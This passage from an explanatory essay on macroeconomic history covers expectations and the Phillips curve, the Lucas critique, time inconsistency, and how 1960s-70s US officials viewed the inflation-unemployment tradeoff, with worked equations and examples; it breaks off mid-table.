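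Aiming for the natural rate of unemployment would not solve the problem. Friedman pointed out that nobody knows what the rate is and that it moves. Even if a central bank knew the rate, targeting only unemployment would not keep inflation stable. In the equation, one accidental year of 5 per cent unemployment permanently raises inflation by half a point, so inflation drifts as such accidents accumulate.

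### Does expected inflation count in full?

The result depends on expected inflation passing into wages and prices one for one. If only half of it does, holding unemployment at 4 per cent in the example leads to steady inflation of 2 per cent. If three quarters of it does, steady inflation is 4 per cent. In such cases there is a permanent tradeoff, though a worse one than the short-run curve suggests. Phelps acknowledged this in a footnote.

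Robert Solow and James Tobin each proposed a test of this in 1967, and Solow's results went against Friedman and Phelps. Sargent showed in *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* that the test could mislead. Since nobody can observe expected inflation directly, Solow and Tobin used a weighted average of past inflation, with weights that added up to one. This is correct if people think that inflation, once it changes, will stay where it is. But if on average only 30 per cent of any inflation survived into the next year, sensible people would expect next year's rate to be 30 per cent of this year's. Wages would then respond weakly to past inflation, and economists using the test would wrongly conclude that workers ignore part of the inflation they expect. Gordon's estimates by the same method moved towards the natural-rate result as he added later years.

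Friedman and Phelps may also get too much credit for the point about expectations. *The historical place of the 'Friedman-Phelps' expectations critique* traces the idea much further back and describes it as commonplace by the late 1960s; Samuelson and Solow had warned that policy might shift their curve. The claim that there is a single natural rate of unemployment was more contestable, and according to the paper, Keynesian economists made a mistake by arguing with Friedman about expectations instead.

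### Rational expectations

In the table, people underestimate inflation for five years in a row and then overestimate it for five. A sensible worker would have noticed the pattern by year 7. In 1961 the American economist John Muth suggested that economists instead assume rational expectations, meaning that people forecast as well as the economist's own model would with the same information. Robert Lucas, then at Carnegie Mellon University, combined this assumption with the natural rate in 1972.

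Wallace and Sargent (1974), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Economic Policy*, and again in a 1975 article, worked out what this did to feedback control. Miller, Nelson and Supel, in *The Rational Expectations Challenge to Policy Activism*, boil the argument down to three equations. Let *y* be the unemployment rate, *m* the growth of money, and *m\** the growth that people expected:

*y*(*t*) = *a*₀ + *a*₁·*y*(*t*−1) + *a*₂·[*m*(*t*) − *m\**(*t*)] + *ε*(*t*)

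*m*(*t*) = *g*₀ + *g*₁·*y*(*t*−1) + *e*(*t*)

*m\**(*t*) = *g*₀ + *g*₁·*y*(*t*−1)

In the first equation unemployment depends on its own past, on the surprise in money growth and on chance (*ε*). The policy rule comes next: the central bank responds to last period's unemployment with strength *g*₁ and misses its aim by a random amount *e*. People know the rule and last period's unemployment, so they expect exactly what the rule prescribes. The surprise is then just *e*, and the first equation becomes

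*y*(*t*) = *a*₀ + *a*₁·*y*(*t*−1) + *a*₂·*e*(*t*) + *ε*(*t*)

Both *g*₀ and *g*₁ have dropped out, so unemployment is the same whether the bank responds to it strongly or never responds, though prices differ. Suppose everyone knows that the bank adds 2 per cent to the money supply whenever unemployment is above 6 per cent. As soon as unemployment passes 6 per cent, workers add 2 per cent to their wage claims and firms add it to their prices. The new money is absorbed by the higher prices, and employment does not rise. In Cooper and Fischer's model a good rule removed the part of each gap that carried over to the next period, but here the carry-over *a*₁ stays the same whatever the bank does. The bank can affect unemployment only through its mistakes, which make unemployment less predictable.

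The result depends on strong assumptions. One is that expected money growth or inflation has no effect of its own on unemployment. The others are that people know how the economy works and what rule the bank follows, have the same information as the bank at the same time, and can change wages and prices as often as the bank changes policy. Tobin said at a 1970 conference that the participants in such an economy would have to be "better econometricians than any of us".

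Miller and colleagues doubted that competition would eliminate bad forecasters, since consumers don't go out of business for forecasting poorly. They considered a mixed population in which some people expect inflation to match last year's and the rest forecast rationally. In the earlier example, if half the population forecasts rationally and knows that the government means to keep unemployment at 4 per cent, inflation rises by two points a year instead of one. If three quarters do, it rises by four points a year. A government can still exploit the tradeoff, but inflation rises faster as the share of rational forecasters grows.

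Sargent's own tests on postwar American data gave mixed results, and he claimed only that the data did not spectacularly contradict the theory. He also proved that if a government never changes its policy rule, a model with a usable tradeoff and a model with none can fit the data equally well.

### Contracts and prices that wait

Many economists who accepted rational expectations criticized the assumption that everyone can adjust at once. Phelps noted that a firm sells this season's goods at prices it printed in a catalogue last season, using information from the season before that, while the central bank can act on newer information. Fischer (1977), in *Long-Term Contracts, Rational Expectations, and the Optimal Money Supply Rule*, built a model in which wage contracts last two periods and half the firms sign new ones each period. Firms and workers forecast rationally and know the bank's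 rule.

Suppose news arrives that total spending will be 2 per cent lower next period. If every firm could renegotiate, wages and prices would fall by 2 per cent and output would not change. In Fischer's model, half the firms are in mid-contract, so prices fall by only one and a third per cent and output falls by two thirds of one per cent. If the central bank's rule adds 2 per cent to the money supply when such news arrives, output does not fall at all. The rule works even though everyone foresaw the bank's response, because half the wages were set before the news. It does not affect output in the long run.

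John Taylor's *Aggregate Dynamics and Staggered Contracts* (1980) goes further by assuming that workers also care how their pay compares with pay in earlier and later contracts. In an example with two-period contracts, newly signed wages jump by 10 per cent for no underlying reason, and the central bank increases the money supply by half as much as prices rise. Prices are 5 per cent above normal at first and about 8 per cent above in the next period, when the other half of the workforce catches up. After that, the excess shrinks by a bit more than a third each period. Output is 2.5 per cent below normal in the first period, about 4 per cent below in the second and 2.6 per cent below in the third. With contracts of only three or four quarters, the model reproduces how slowly American unemployment falls back after a shock.

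Systematic policy therefore matters in Taylor's economy. A stricter rule ends the inflation sooner but reduces output more, and workers who expect strictness ask for lower wages in the first place. These models do not explain the contracts themselves. Miller and colleagues complained that assuming fixed prices is no theory, since a theory would show why sensible people agree to fix them. Fischer appealed to the cost of frequent negotiation, a plausible explanation that he did not derive.

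### Time inconsistency

Friedman had argued for fixed rules because governments did not know enough to steer the economy well. A government with good judgement could answer that it did not need to commit to a rule, since it could follow the rule whenever the rule was right. Until 1977, as Fischer later observed, this seemed to settle the matter in favour of discretion.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a government with perfect knowledge and good intentions can do worse with discretion than by following a rule. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. The government announces that it will not pay for flood defences. People expect it to build them anyway once there are enough houses, because by then that will be the best thing to do. So people build houses there, and the government builds the defences. Patents pose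 the same problem, because once something has been invented, it is efficient to let everyone copy it. Economists call a plan time inconsistent when it is the best one to announce beforehand but not the best one to carry out later.

For inflation the algebra is short. Robert Barro and David Gordon gave it much of its standard form in 1983. The government wants to minimise the loss

*π*² + *b*·(*u* − *û*)²

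where *û* is the unemployment rate it would like and *b* is the weight it gives to unemployment. Unemployment follows

*u* = *u\** − *a*·(*π* − *πe*)

where *u\** is the natural rate. The government wants *û* below *u\**, perhaps because taxes and unemployment benefits keep the natural rate higher than is good for the country. It chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations. Substituting the second line into the first and setting the derivative with respect to *π* to zero gives

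*π* = [*ab*·(*u\** − *û*) + *a*²*b*·*πe*] / (1 + *a*²*b*)

People with rational expectations foresee this choice, so *πe* must equal *π*. The solution is *π* = *ab*·(*u\** − *û*), with unemployment at *u\**, so the inflation creates no extra jobs.

The earlier example corresponds to *a* = 2 and *u\** = 6. With *û* = 4 and *b* = 1, inflation under discretion is 4 per cent.

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government chooses | Unemployment | Loss |
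|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 14 | 100 |

If people expect stable prices, the government does best to create 0.8 per cent inflation, which cuts its loss from 4 to 0.8. People know this, so they do not expect stable prices. If they expected 0.8 per cent, the government would choose 1.44, and expected and actual inflation would keep rising until both reached 4 per cent, where the government no longer gains by surprising anyone. The loss is then five times what it would be under a binding promise of zero inflation. Choosing zero inflation while people still expect 4 per cent would not help, because it would cause mass unemployment. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey 2003) stresses that this outcome is surprising because it occurs even in a society of identical households, with no greedy ruler and no conflicting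 interests.

Kydland and Prescott rejected the optimal-control methods that some economists wanted finance ministries to adopt, because those methods take people's responses as given, while people respond to the policy they expect. They imagined a government that estimates a model, computes the best policy, applies it, then re-estimates the model on the new behaviour and starts again. In most of their examples, which concerned tax credits for investment, this cycle settled on a policy worse than a good fixed rule. In others it never settled, and the attempts at stabilisation made the economy less stable. They suggested that Congress write simple monetary and fiscal rules into law, with any change taking effect only after two years.

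Barro and Gordon noticed that governments also have reputations. Suppose people expect zero inflation as long as the government delivers it, but expect 4 per cent for one period after any surprise. Surprise inflation reduces the government's loss by 3.2 now and increases it by 16 in the next period, so a government keeps inflation at zero if it gives the next period more than a fifth of the weight of the present one. A government about to leave office may give it less.

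Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist who was vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve from 1994 to 1996, rejected the premise, writing in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that he had never seen the temptation at work in his time at the Fed. A central bank can aim for the natural rate, and with *û* equal to *u\** the formula gives zero inflation. Bennett McCallum of Carnegie Mellon University argued in 1995 that even a bank that would like lower unemployment can see that giving in to the temptation every period does not achieve it, and can decide to stop. Defenders of the theory reply that the bank still gains by giving in during any single period, so its restraint needs an explanation, which may be reputation.

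American officials in the 1960s aimed for an unemployment rate below Gordon's later estimate of the natural rate, but they thought they were aiming for full employment. Their inflation therefore looks more like the result of a mistaken estimate than of a knowing attempt to push unemployment below the natural rate.

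## Theory: why past regularities mislead about new policies

Robert Lucas argued that a government that has misjudged the natural rate of unemployment cannot make its model a reliable guide to new policies by re-estimating it with more data. The model's coefficients describe how people behaved under the old policies, and a new policy gives them reasons to behave differently. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) applied this argument, now called the Lucas critique, to consumer spending, business investment and the Phillips curve.

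Lucas was trying to explain a conflict between the natural-rate theory and the large econometric models. According to the theory, permanently higher inflation does not change average unemployment. Economists had tested this by simulating steady inflation in the models, and the results consistently contradicted it. Lucas thought these simulations could not settle the question.

### The framework Lucas attacked

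Lucas summarised the standard approach, which he traced to Tinbergen, in one equation:

*y*(*t*+1) = *F*(*y*(*t*), *x*(*t*), *θ*, *ε*(*t*))

Here *y* is the state of the economy (unemployment, inflation, output), *x* is the set of variables determined outside the model, including taxes and the money supply, and *ε* is chance. The economist chooses the form of the equations, *F*, and estimates the coefficients, *θ*, from past data. To evaluate policies, the economist runs the equations forward under different future paths for *x* and compares the results. This procedure produced the "long-run Phillips curves" of the time, in which each point shows the average unemployment and inflation under one simulated policy. The comparison makes sense only if *θ* stays the same whichever path the government chooses.

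If *θ* is fixed, accurate forecasts are good evidence that a model can also evaluate policies. But Lucas noticed that forecasters did not act as if *θ* were fixed. They left out the figures for 1929 to 1946, although unusual years should have been especially informative. They kept re-estimating their equations. When an equation had recently erred in one direction, they shifted its constant term by the average error. The forecasters who ran the Wharton model at the University of Pennsylvania predicted better with such adjustments than the published equations did alone.

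Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had described an economy in which these habits make sense. In their version, *θ* takes a small random step each period, so recent data deserve the most weight. Forecasts for the next quarter can then be very good while long-run simulations are worthless, because the steps add up. If a coefficient typically moves by 0.05 in a quarter, it will typically be 0.5 away from its starting value after twenty-five years, and the uncertainty grows without limit. Lucas could therefore praise the forecasters' success and still deny that it supported their policy advice.

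Lucas argued that *θ* should move with policy because of people's expectations, not random drift. The coefficients summarise people's decisions, and almost any decision worth modelling depends on a view of the future. A household has to guess its future income and a company its future taxes. Holding *θ* fixed while changing the policy assumes that people go on expecting the old policy.

### A temporary tax

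Lucas began with consumer spending, where he thought the theory was soundest. Friedman had proposed that households spend according to their permanent income, roughly the steady income they expect over the long run. Muth had shown under what conditions a household's best estimate of this income is a weighted average of its present and past incomes, with smaller weights on earlier years. Under those conditions, an economist who fits such an average to the household's spending will forecast that spending well.

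Suppose a household spends all its permanent income, counts next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's, and gives each past year 30 per cent less weight than the year after it. The government then imposes a tax of $100 a year. The fitted equation predicts that spending falls by $33.50 in the first year, whether or not the tax is permanent, because it uses only present and past incomes. A household that knows the tax is permanent cuts its spending by the full $100. If it knows the tax will last one year, its permanent income falls by only $5, and so does its spending. The equation therefore predicts about a third of the true effect for the permanent tax and nearly seven times the true effect for the one-year tax.

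For the permanent tax, the error fades as years of lower income enter the average, and the prediction reaches $84 by the fifth year. Lucas showed that the error never fades if the change in income grows at a steady rate. He also noted that an income tax surcharge announced as temporary would throw off even short-term forecasts, since households would immediately spend a larger share of their remaining income, as American households did in 1968.

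### The investment tax credit

In 1962 Congress introduced an investment tax credit, which let companies subtract part of the price of new equipment from their tax bills. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated its effects in 1967, assuming that companies treated every tax change as permanent. This assumption hardly matters for many questions about taxation, but it does matter when a government uses the credit to fight recessions, because the government then wants companies to buy equipment before the credit ends.

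Lucas's argument is easiest to follow by working out what it costs a company to use a $100 machine for a year. This example uses Lucas's rates, a cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent, and assumes a credit of 10 per cent. Without the credit, the machine has cost the company $114 by the end of the year, including the cost of capital, and is worth $85, so the year's use has cost $29.

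With a permanent credit, the company pays only $90 for the machine, or $102.60 including the cost of capital. But other companies can also buy new machines for $90, so its used machine is worth only $76.50. The year's use costs $26.10, which is $2.90 less than without the credit. If the credit is certain to end after this year, the company still pays $90, but its used machine is worth the full $85, so the year's use costs $17.60.

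Companies that expect the credit to come back also have a reason to wait. If it will certainly return next year, a machine bought today for $100 will then have to compete with new ones that cost $90, so using it for the year costs $37.50.

| Pattern of the credit | Cost when off | Cost when on | Difference | Relative to permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never expected, then permanent | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 | 1 |
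| Off for five years on average, on for one | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 | 4.5 |
| On and off in alternate years | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 | 6.9 |

With *r* for the cost of capital and *δ* for depreciation, Lucas's formula for the alternating credit is (2 + *r* − *δ*)/(*r* + *δ*), which is 1.99/0.29, or about 7. For the credit that is on one year in six, it is [1 + *r* + (1 − *δ*)/5]/(*r* + *δ*), or about 4.5. Companies' demand for equipment changes in proportion to the cost, so switching on a brief credit has several times the effect that Hall and Jorgenson's method predicts.

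Companies would otherwise have made much of the extra investment in another year. Averaged over good and bad years, the alternating credit lowers the cost by $1.45, exactly half as much as the permanent one, which is available twice as often. The exact ratios depend on Lucas's assumption that companies adjust fully within a year. He expected more realistic delays to lower them somewhat, but not enough to make the standard estimates reliable.

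The critique implies that a fitted model gives the wrong size, and occasionally the wrong sign, for a policy's effect when people understand that policy differently from earlier ones. It does not imply that government action is useless, since the policy in this example had a stronger effect than the model predicted.

### The Phillips curve as a product of steady policy

Lucas's third example explains why a tradeoff between inflation and output can look solid for decades. Sellers work in many separate markets. Each sees the price in its own market but not the general price level, so a seller facing a higher price cannot tell whether its goods have become more valuable or everything has become dearer. It guesses a bit of both and produces somewhat more. Adding up all the sellers gives

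*y* = *θβ* · (*P* − expected *P*) + trend

where *y* is output and *P* the general price level, both in logarithms. The coefficient *β* measures how willing sellers are to produce more now for a better relative price. Lucas reused the letter *θ* for the share of a surprising price that sellers put down to their own market. It equals *τ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²), where *τ*² is the variance of prices between markets and *σ*² the variance of surprises in the general price level.

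Suppose *θ* is one half, *β* is 1 and inflation varies around an average of 2 per cent, which is also what people expect. In years when inflation is 4 per cent, output is 1 per cent above trend, and in years of zero inflation it is 1 per cent below. The points lie on a straight line, and adding past inflation to the equation does not improve the fit. A government might conclude that 4 per cent inflation would raise output permanently. If it raises average inflation to 4 per cent and people come to expect it, output returns to trend.

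Friedman and Phelps had already argued that the tradeoff shifts when a government tries to exploit it. In Lucas's version, a government that tries hard to exploit the tradeoff can also flatten it. If erratic policy doubles the typical size of surprises in the general price level, *σ*² quadruples and *θ* falls from one half to one fifth. Sellers then attribute most of any price rise to general inflation, and each point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.2 per cent instead of 0.5.

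If inflation tends to persist, the fitted equation will even show an apparent long-run tradeoff, for the reason Sargent gave when he criticized the tests by Solow and Tobin.

### Stable rules and improvised measures

Lucas proposed a different framework for evaluating policy. The government follows a rule with parameters *λ*, which links its actions to the state of the economy apart from random departures, and people's behaviour depends on the rule:

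*y*(*t*+1) = *F*(*y*(*t*), *x*(*t*), *θ*(*λ*), *ε*(*t*))

A change of policy is now a change in *λ*. It affects the economy directly, through the taxes or money the government sets, and indirectly, through *θ*. The economist's job is to find out how *θ* depends on *λ*. Lucas thought this was possible when the government changes its rule openly and people understand the change. He expected good estimates for tax adjustments that the law ties to the state of the economy in a stable way.

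If the government instead makes a series of decisions that follow no announced pattern, people learn about the new policy gradually and may at first mistake it for extra noise, so nobody can say when or how their behaviour will change. Lucas could not properly assess the 1962 tax credit because it was new and he did not know what pattern companies thought it belonged to. He wrote that policymakers who want to forecast the response of citizens "must take the latter into their confidence".

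Lucas allowed that a capable official with discretion might outperform any rule, but he argued that no one could show this from evidence in advance. Kydland and Prescott went further a year later and claimed that rules produce better results. Lucas also rejected the practical compromise of using the models only for the next few quarters. He wrote that the Phillips curves of the 1960s had roughly predicted the early stage of the inflation but not the unfavourable shift that followed.

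*Academic Macroeconomics and Policymaking* points out that the argument only requires people to look ahead, because their response to a decision today will then depend on what they think the government will do later. They need not be as clever as Muth and Lucas assumed. Tobin's joke about economies full of econometricians is a good objection to the claim that foreseen policy has no effect on employment, but it does not weaken most of the Lucas critique.

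### Forecasting and policy evaluation

Lucas said that earlier writers had at least implied almost everything in his essay. He named Friedman's work on consumption, Muth, and the Chicago economist Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* appeared in 1921. He credited Knight with the underlying idea that outsiders can predict people's responses only when both share a view of what is likely to happen. He also named Jacob Marschak and Tinbergen, both founders of econometrics. Marschak had explained in 1953 why someone planning to change the structure behind a relation needs to know that structure, while a forecaster often does not. Tinbergen originated the framework Lucas was attacking, but had partly qualified it himself by treating reforms of an economy's structure separately from changes in the setting of an instrument.

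The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo gave a simple illustration of the problem in 1944. Testing a car on a flat, dry road can reveal an accurate relation between the pressure on the accelerator and the car's speed. A driver can use this relation without knowing anything about engines, but can't use it to predict what happens if a mechanic alters the engine.

Lucas and Sargent (1978), in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, put this in statistical terms. To forecast, an economist needs only the pattern linking present and past values, which ordinary regression can estimate. To evaluate a new policy, the economist must also know which relations will survive it, and the same pattern is compatible with infinitely many sets of underlying relations. Sargent had already shown that an economy with a usable tradeoff can produce the same pattern as one without. In the example above, an economy where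 output is always 1 per cent below trend at zero inflation and half a point higher for every point of inflation would produce exactly the same figures as Lucas's, as long as average inflation stayed at 2 per cent.

Forecasting success can also mislead about policy. *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts* argues that when every model is somewhat wrong, the best forecasts may come from methods with no causal content, such as shifting a model's constant term to match recent errors, and these methods have no implications for policy.

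The inference also fails in the other direction. *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* attributes forecast failures to large, unexpected shifts in the average levels of economic variables, and argues that these failures need not count against using a model for policy. An equation could correctly estimate that a $100 tax cut raises spending by $40 and still forecast badly in the year a war starts. So the failures of the 1970s are weaker evidence for Lucas's diagnosis than they first appear.

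Christopher Sims, then at Minnesota with Sargent, drew a less drastic conclusion from similar doubts (Sims 1980). He called the assumptions that gave the large models their claimed causal structure "incredible", but thought the models were still useful for forecasting and policy analysis. He preferred to estimate how a few variables move together over time with as few assumptions as possible, an approach called vector autoregression.

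### Is a new rule different from any other decision?

Many economists took the critique to mean that they should advise governments only on the choice of rule. In this view, a central bank's interest rate decisions under an existing rule are just random departures from it, and only a change in the rule matters. Sims (2006), in *Improving Monetary Policy Models*, called this view inconsistent. A government that can change its rule once can change it again, so a new rule is also an uncertain event, and people already have beliefs about how likely it is.

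Sims accepted that the effect of an interest-rate rise depends on whether people expect more rises to follow, but the effect of a new rule also depends on beliefs. If a central bank adopts a tougher response to inflation, people will ask whether it would keep to it when rising energy prices caused both inflation and recession. Economists usually avoided the Lucas critique by assuming that nobody foresaw the new rule and that everyone then believed it would last for ever. Sims thought this repeated the mistake Lucas had criticised. Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon made a similar argument in the 1980s, and Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, agreed that this argument turned the critique against Lucas and Sargent's own method.

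This reply shows that routine decisions are a legitimate subject of analysis, but not that old estimates are reliable for any particular decision. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) offers a test, using a model economy where the central bank alternates between low money growth, about 3 per cent a year, and high growth, about 13 per cent. Low growth lasts thirty years on average and high growth ten. People know both patterns but have to infer which one currently applies from the money growth they observe. At the start they are 98 per cent sure of low growth.

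Leeper and Zha then simulated the same total monetary stimulus delivered in two ways. In one simulation, the bank exceeded its normal policy by two thirds of a standard deviation every month for four years. No single month looked remarkable, but people's confidence in low growth gradually fell to 4 per cent. By the end, this change in expectations had reduced output by nearly 4 per cent, cancelling the direct benefit of the stimulus. In the other, the bank delivered a shock of eight standard deviations in each of the first four months and then stopped. People were briefly almost certain that the policy had changed but then returned to their old belief, and after four years the effect of changed expectations was very small.

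An intervention counts as modest if its direct effects stay well within two standard deviations of their normal variation. Leeper and Zha found that many of the options the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest by this test, so economists can trust ordinary estimates of their effects. When Leeper and Zha used two patterns closer to American experience, with money growth of 6.4 and 9.4 per cent, even the four-year stimulus barely changed people's beliefs. But the results depend on the patterns people already know, and the test can mislead if people's initial beliefs are shaky. The finding about persistence also raises doubts about policy in the 1960s. Holding unemployment a little too low year after year looked cautious at each step, but it is closer to the small, steady stimulus than to the brief shock.

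Another reply is to combine estimates of how the economy responded to past policy surprises. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, start from models in which policy affects people's behavior only through the interest rates they expect. Suppose a new rule would raise rates by one point this year and half a point next year. If economists know how the economy responded to a surprise rise and to news of a rise a year ahead, they can combine the two responses so that the expected path of rates matches the new rule. In these models, people who expect the same path behave the same way, so the combined response predicts the rule's effect even though nobody has tried it.

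In principle the method needs a separate piece of evidence for every future period, and McKay and Wolf had two well-studied kinds of interest-rate surprise. These were enough to approximate several alternative rules closely, but not a fixed interest rate. The method fails if people infer hidden information from the central bank's actions, as they do in Lucas's 1972 model. It also works poorly for a change in the inflation target, because it assumes that the economy fluctuates around an unchanged long-run position. It is therefore more useful for choosing between ways of smoothing the business cycle than for predicting the effects of permanently higher inflation, the question that divided economists in the 1960s.

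Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) still face this issue in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, where they calculate the best path for American interest rates over eight quarters from the start of 2006. To deliver that path through surprises, the Federal Reserve would have had to surprise people by a large amount for several quarters in a row, which Kitagawa and Martinalli find hard to believe. Their alternative is for the Federal Reserve to announce the path in advance, but then the prediction depends on people believing the announcement.

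### How deep are "deep" parameters?

Lucas's approach can produce forecasts only if something stays the same when policy changes. Economists came to look for this in people's tastes and in technology, which they call deep parameters, and to derive behaviour from them. Eric Leeper told the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that one wrong reaction to Lucas's critique had been paralysis, and the other was to conclude from the new models that "we can sally forth and fine-tune the way we always wanted to".

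There is less evidence that deep parameters are fixed than their name suggests. Lucas expected *β* in his Phillips-curve example to be reasonably stable because it reflected how easily firms can store goods and how willing people are to work more now and less later. He also accepted that technology drifts for reasons unrelated to policy. In a later passage, quoted in a reader's comment on Glasner (2013), *The Lucas Critique Revisited*, he wrote only that "it seems reasonable to hope" that tastes and technology do not vary systematically.

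David Glasner's own, more basic objection is that prices, incomes and spending all depend on each other, so a household's demand for a good is no more independent of the state of the economy than the Phillips curve is. Lucas avoided the problem by assuming a single good, so the only mistake people could make was misjudging the general price level. Glasner compares this to proving something about all triangles by drawing an equilateral one. He suspects that if higher output in one market raised demand in others, departures from trend might build on each other and the result might change. He had not worked out such a model, so this is a conjecture, and it bears more on Lucas's conclusion about inflation than on the general warning about relations fitted to past data.

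Many supposedly deep parameters are included to make a model fit the data. Sims (2007) noted in *Monetary Policy Models* that the models central banks were adopting could match the sluggishness of real economies only by assuming strong consumer habits and high costs of changing investment. Many economists doubted that these assumptions described anyone's actual tastes or technology. A coefficient that only reflects how slowly people reacted in the past could change when policy does. The same objection applies to the wage contracts in Fischer's and Taylor's models, since workers who fear high inflation may insist on shorter contracts.

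Keynesian economists mostly answered Lucas on practical grounds. According to Sergi, they argued that their models' coefficients had stayed stable through the 1970s and that adding supply shocks to the models explained stagflation more simply. By contrast, *Fixed Models in a Changing World* argues that even models built to meet Lucas's critique allow only a fixed set of policy regimes, whereas behaviour, technology and institutions change in ways nobody can assign probabilities to beforehand. If so, knowing how people behaved under every past rule would not be enough to predict how they would respond to a new kind of policy.

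## What policymakers believed: evidence from reports, speeches and minutes

Friedman, Phelps and Lucas all warned governments against picking a point on an estimated curve and trying to stay there. In the usual history of the 1970s, governments did that. *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips Curve* (Forder, 2010) quotes a version that Sargent published in 1999, in which Samuelson and Solow "taught that the Phillips curve was exploitable", many economists agreed within a decade, and policymakers carried out the recommendation. This history claims that officials believed higher inflation would permanently lower unemployment, and that they chose inflation for that reason. The documents support the first claim for a few years in Washington, but their support for the second is much weaker.

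### The Economic Reports of the 1960s

The best evidence for the usual story comes from the Economic Report of the President, which the Council of Economic Advisers writes each year. *The Evolution of Economic Understanding and Postwar Stabilization Policy* (Romer and Romer, 2002) compares these reports with the minutes of the Federal Reserve's policy committee. Committee members first expected the minutes to stay confidential and later expected publication after five years, so they could speak fairly frankly. The paper uses only records made around the time of each decision, because later events affect people's memories.

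In the 1950s officials at the Federal Reserve and the Council of Economic Advisers thought that pushing unemployment too low would backfire. William McChesney Martin, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told the Federal Open Market Committee in August 1958 that renewed inflation might briefly cut the number of unemployed from five million to four million, but that it might later rise to ten or fifteen million. Kennedy's Council was more hopeful, and in 1962 called 4 per cent unemployment a "reasonable and prudent" target. In 1967, with unemployment just below 4 per cent, the Council wrote that the economy was in "the range of trade-off between falling unemployment and rising prices" and asked how to weigh the benefits against the harm. Its 1969 report, published thirteen months after Friedman's address, plotted inflation against unemployment for 1954 to 1968 and called the choice of how hard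 to run the economy "a social judgment".

By then the Council clearly believed in a lasting tradeoff, but it had not necessarily accepted higher inflation to lower unemployment. When taxes were cut in 1964, the Council saw plenty of slack in the economy, and Romer and Romer find only hints of a tradeoff in the reports of 1962 to 1964. The Council blamed the rise in inflation in 1965 on food and commodity prices, and the rise in 1966 partly on the economy approaching its potential too fast. It expected neither rise to last, so it had not decided to live with higher inflation.

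The Romers found no explicit statement of a long-run tradeoff in the Federal Reserve's records from the 1960s, and Martin was still arguing the opposite in January 1966. But his committee shared the Council's optimism about slack. In early 1968, with unemployment at 3.7 per cent, it expected inflation to fall.

DeLong gives a later example of the same optimism. In April 1969 Okun, who had just left the Council, suggested that 4 per cent unemployment and 2 per cent inflation might be compatible in the long term. The United States had done better than that on both counts in only one year since the war. DeLong thinks the Great Depression explains this optimism better than the Phillips curve does. The Depression had taught economists to see every slump as a shortfall from what the economy could produce, not as the low half of a swing around a normal level. They also had no good theory of why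 much unemployment should remain in good times. In his view, only economists' caution could have restrained Democratic governments that thought any unemployment rate too high, and in the 1960s economists did not urge caution.

### Is the exploited curve a myth?

James Forder, an economist at Oxford, rejects the usual story altogether. In *Nine views of the Phillips curve* (2019), he argues that practically nobody in the 1960s thought inflation could lower unemployment for long, and that nobody took that lesson from Phillips.

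In Forder's account, Samuelson and Solow were trying to explain why American prices had crept up in 1955–57 although unemployment seemed too high for excessive demand to be the cause. If unions or large firms were pushing up costs, persuasion or wage guidelines might deliver stable prices and full employment together. Samuelson and Solow concluded that they could not determine from the data which explanation was right. In Forder's reading, their "menu" measured how bad the dilemma was. They described the stable-price and low-unemployment options in matching words, did not choose between them, and ended by hoping that something could improve the curve. Forder searched the 1960s literature for anyone who both read them as advocating inflation and accepted that advice, and found no one.

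Solow later recalled that he and Samuelson were looking at Phillips's British diagrams when Samuelson asked him whether the relation looked reversible. He answered, "Yeah, I'm inclined to believe it". Historians often quote this as a confession, but Solow went on to say that the American data did not show the same stability.

Forder also thinks the name caused confusion. He counts eight genuine uses of "Phillips curve", ranging from a supposed law of wages to almost any equation that explained wage growth. Some of those equations came from economists who wanted to show that unemployment was not the main influence on wages. By 1978 a survey of "the Phillips curve literature" could include them all, which made it easy to imagine a consensus that had never existed.

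Schwarzer (2016), in *Price Stability versus Full Employment*, expected the original papers to match the textbook account and was surprised that they did not. He did find one economist, Grant Reuber, who in 1962 calculated the best point on the Phillips curve for Canada and proposed accepting some inflation to reduce unemployment. Reuber knew that expectations could shift the curve, but he thought the evidence showed that it had not shifted.

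Forder's case is strong for Samuelson and Solow and for most academic writing. It is weaker for the government, because the Council's reports of 1967 and 1969 contain the belief he says hardly anyone held. Quiggin suggests in a 2013 blog post, *The state of macroeconomics*, that Keynesian economists put their caveats in journal articles but played them down in policy discussions. He cites no documents for this, but it would explain the contrast between the 1960 paper and the later reports.

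### The 1970s: a tradeoff abandoned and inflation higher

Belief in a lasting tradeoff between inflation and unemployment disappeared from the official record shortly before the worst inflation. The Federal Open Market Committee began to discuss expected inflation seriously in December 1968. By January 1970, Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers had accepted Friedman and Phelps's natural-rate theory, and it wrote that "inflations have seldom ended without a temporary rise in unemployment".

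Officials' estimates were too optimistic, though. The Council put normal unemployment at 3.8 per cent, lower than Kennedy's target. It projected that keeping output about 2 per cent below potential for three years would cut inflation by about three percentage points. In March 1971 the Federal Reserve's staff reported that stimulus could bring unemployment down to 4 per cent by the end of 1972 while inflation fell considerably.

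When inflation did not fall as expected, officials could conclude either that normal unemployment was higher than they had thought or that unemployment no longer restrained prices. Arthur Burns, chairman of the Federal Reserve since February 1970, drew the second conclusion. He told the committee in June 1971 that "the old rules were no longer working" and that even much higher unemployment would not appreciably reduce wage pressures. The table traces both beliefs through the documents that Romer and Romer collected.

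| Year | Unemployment officials thought sustainable (%) | Would more unemployment lower inflation? |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.8 | Yes, at modest cost |
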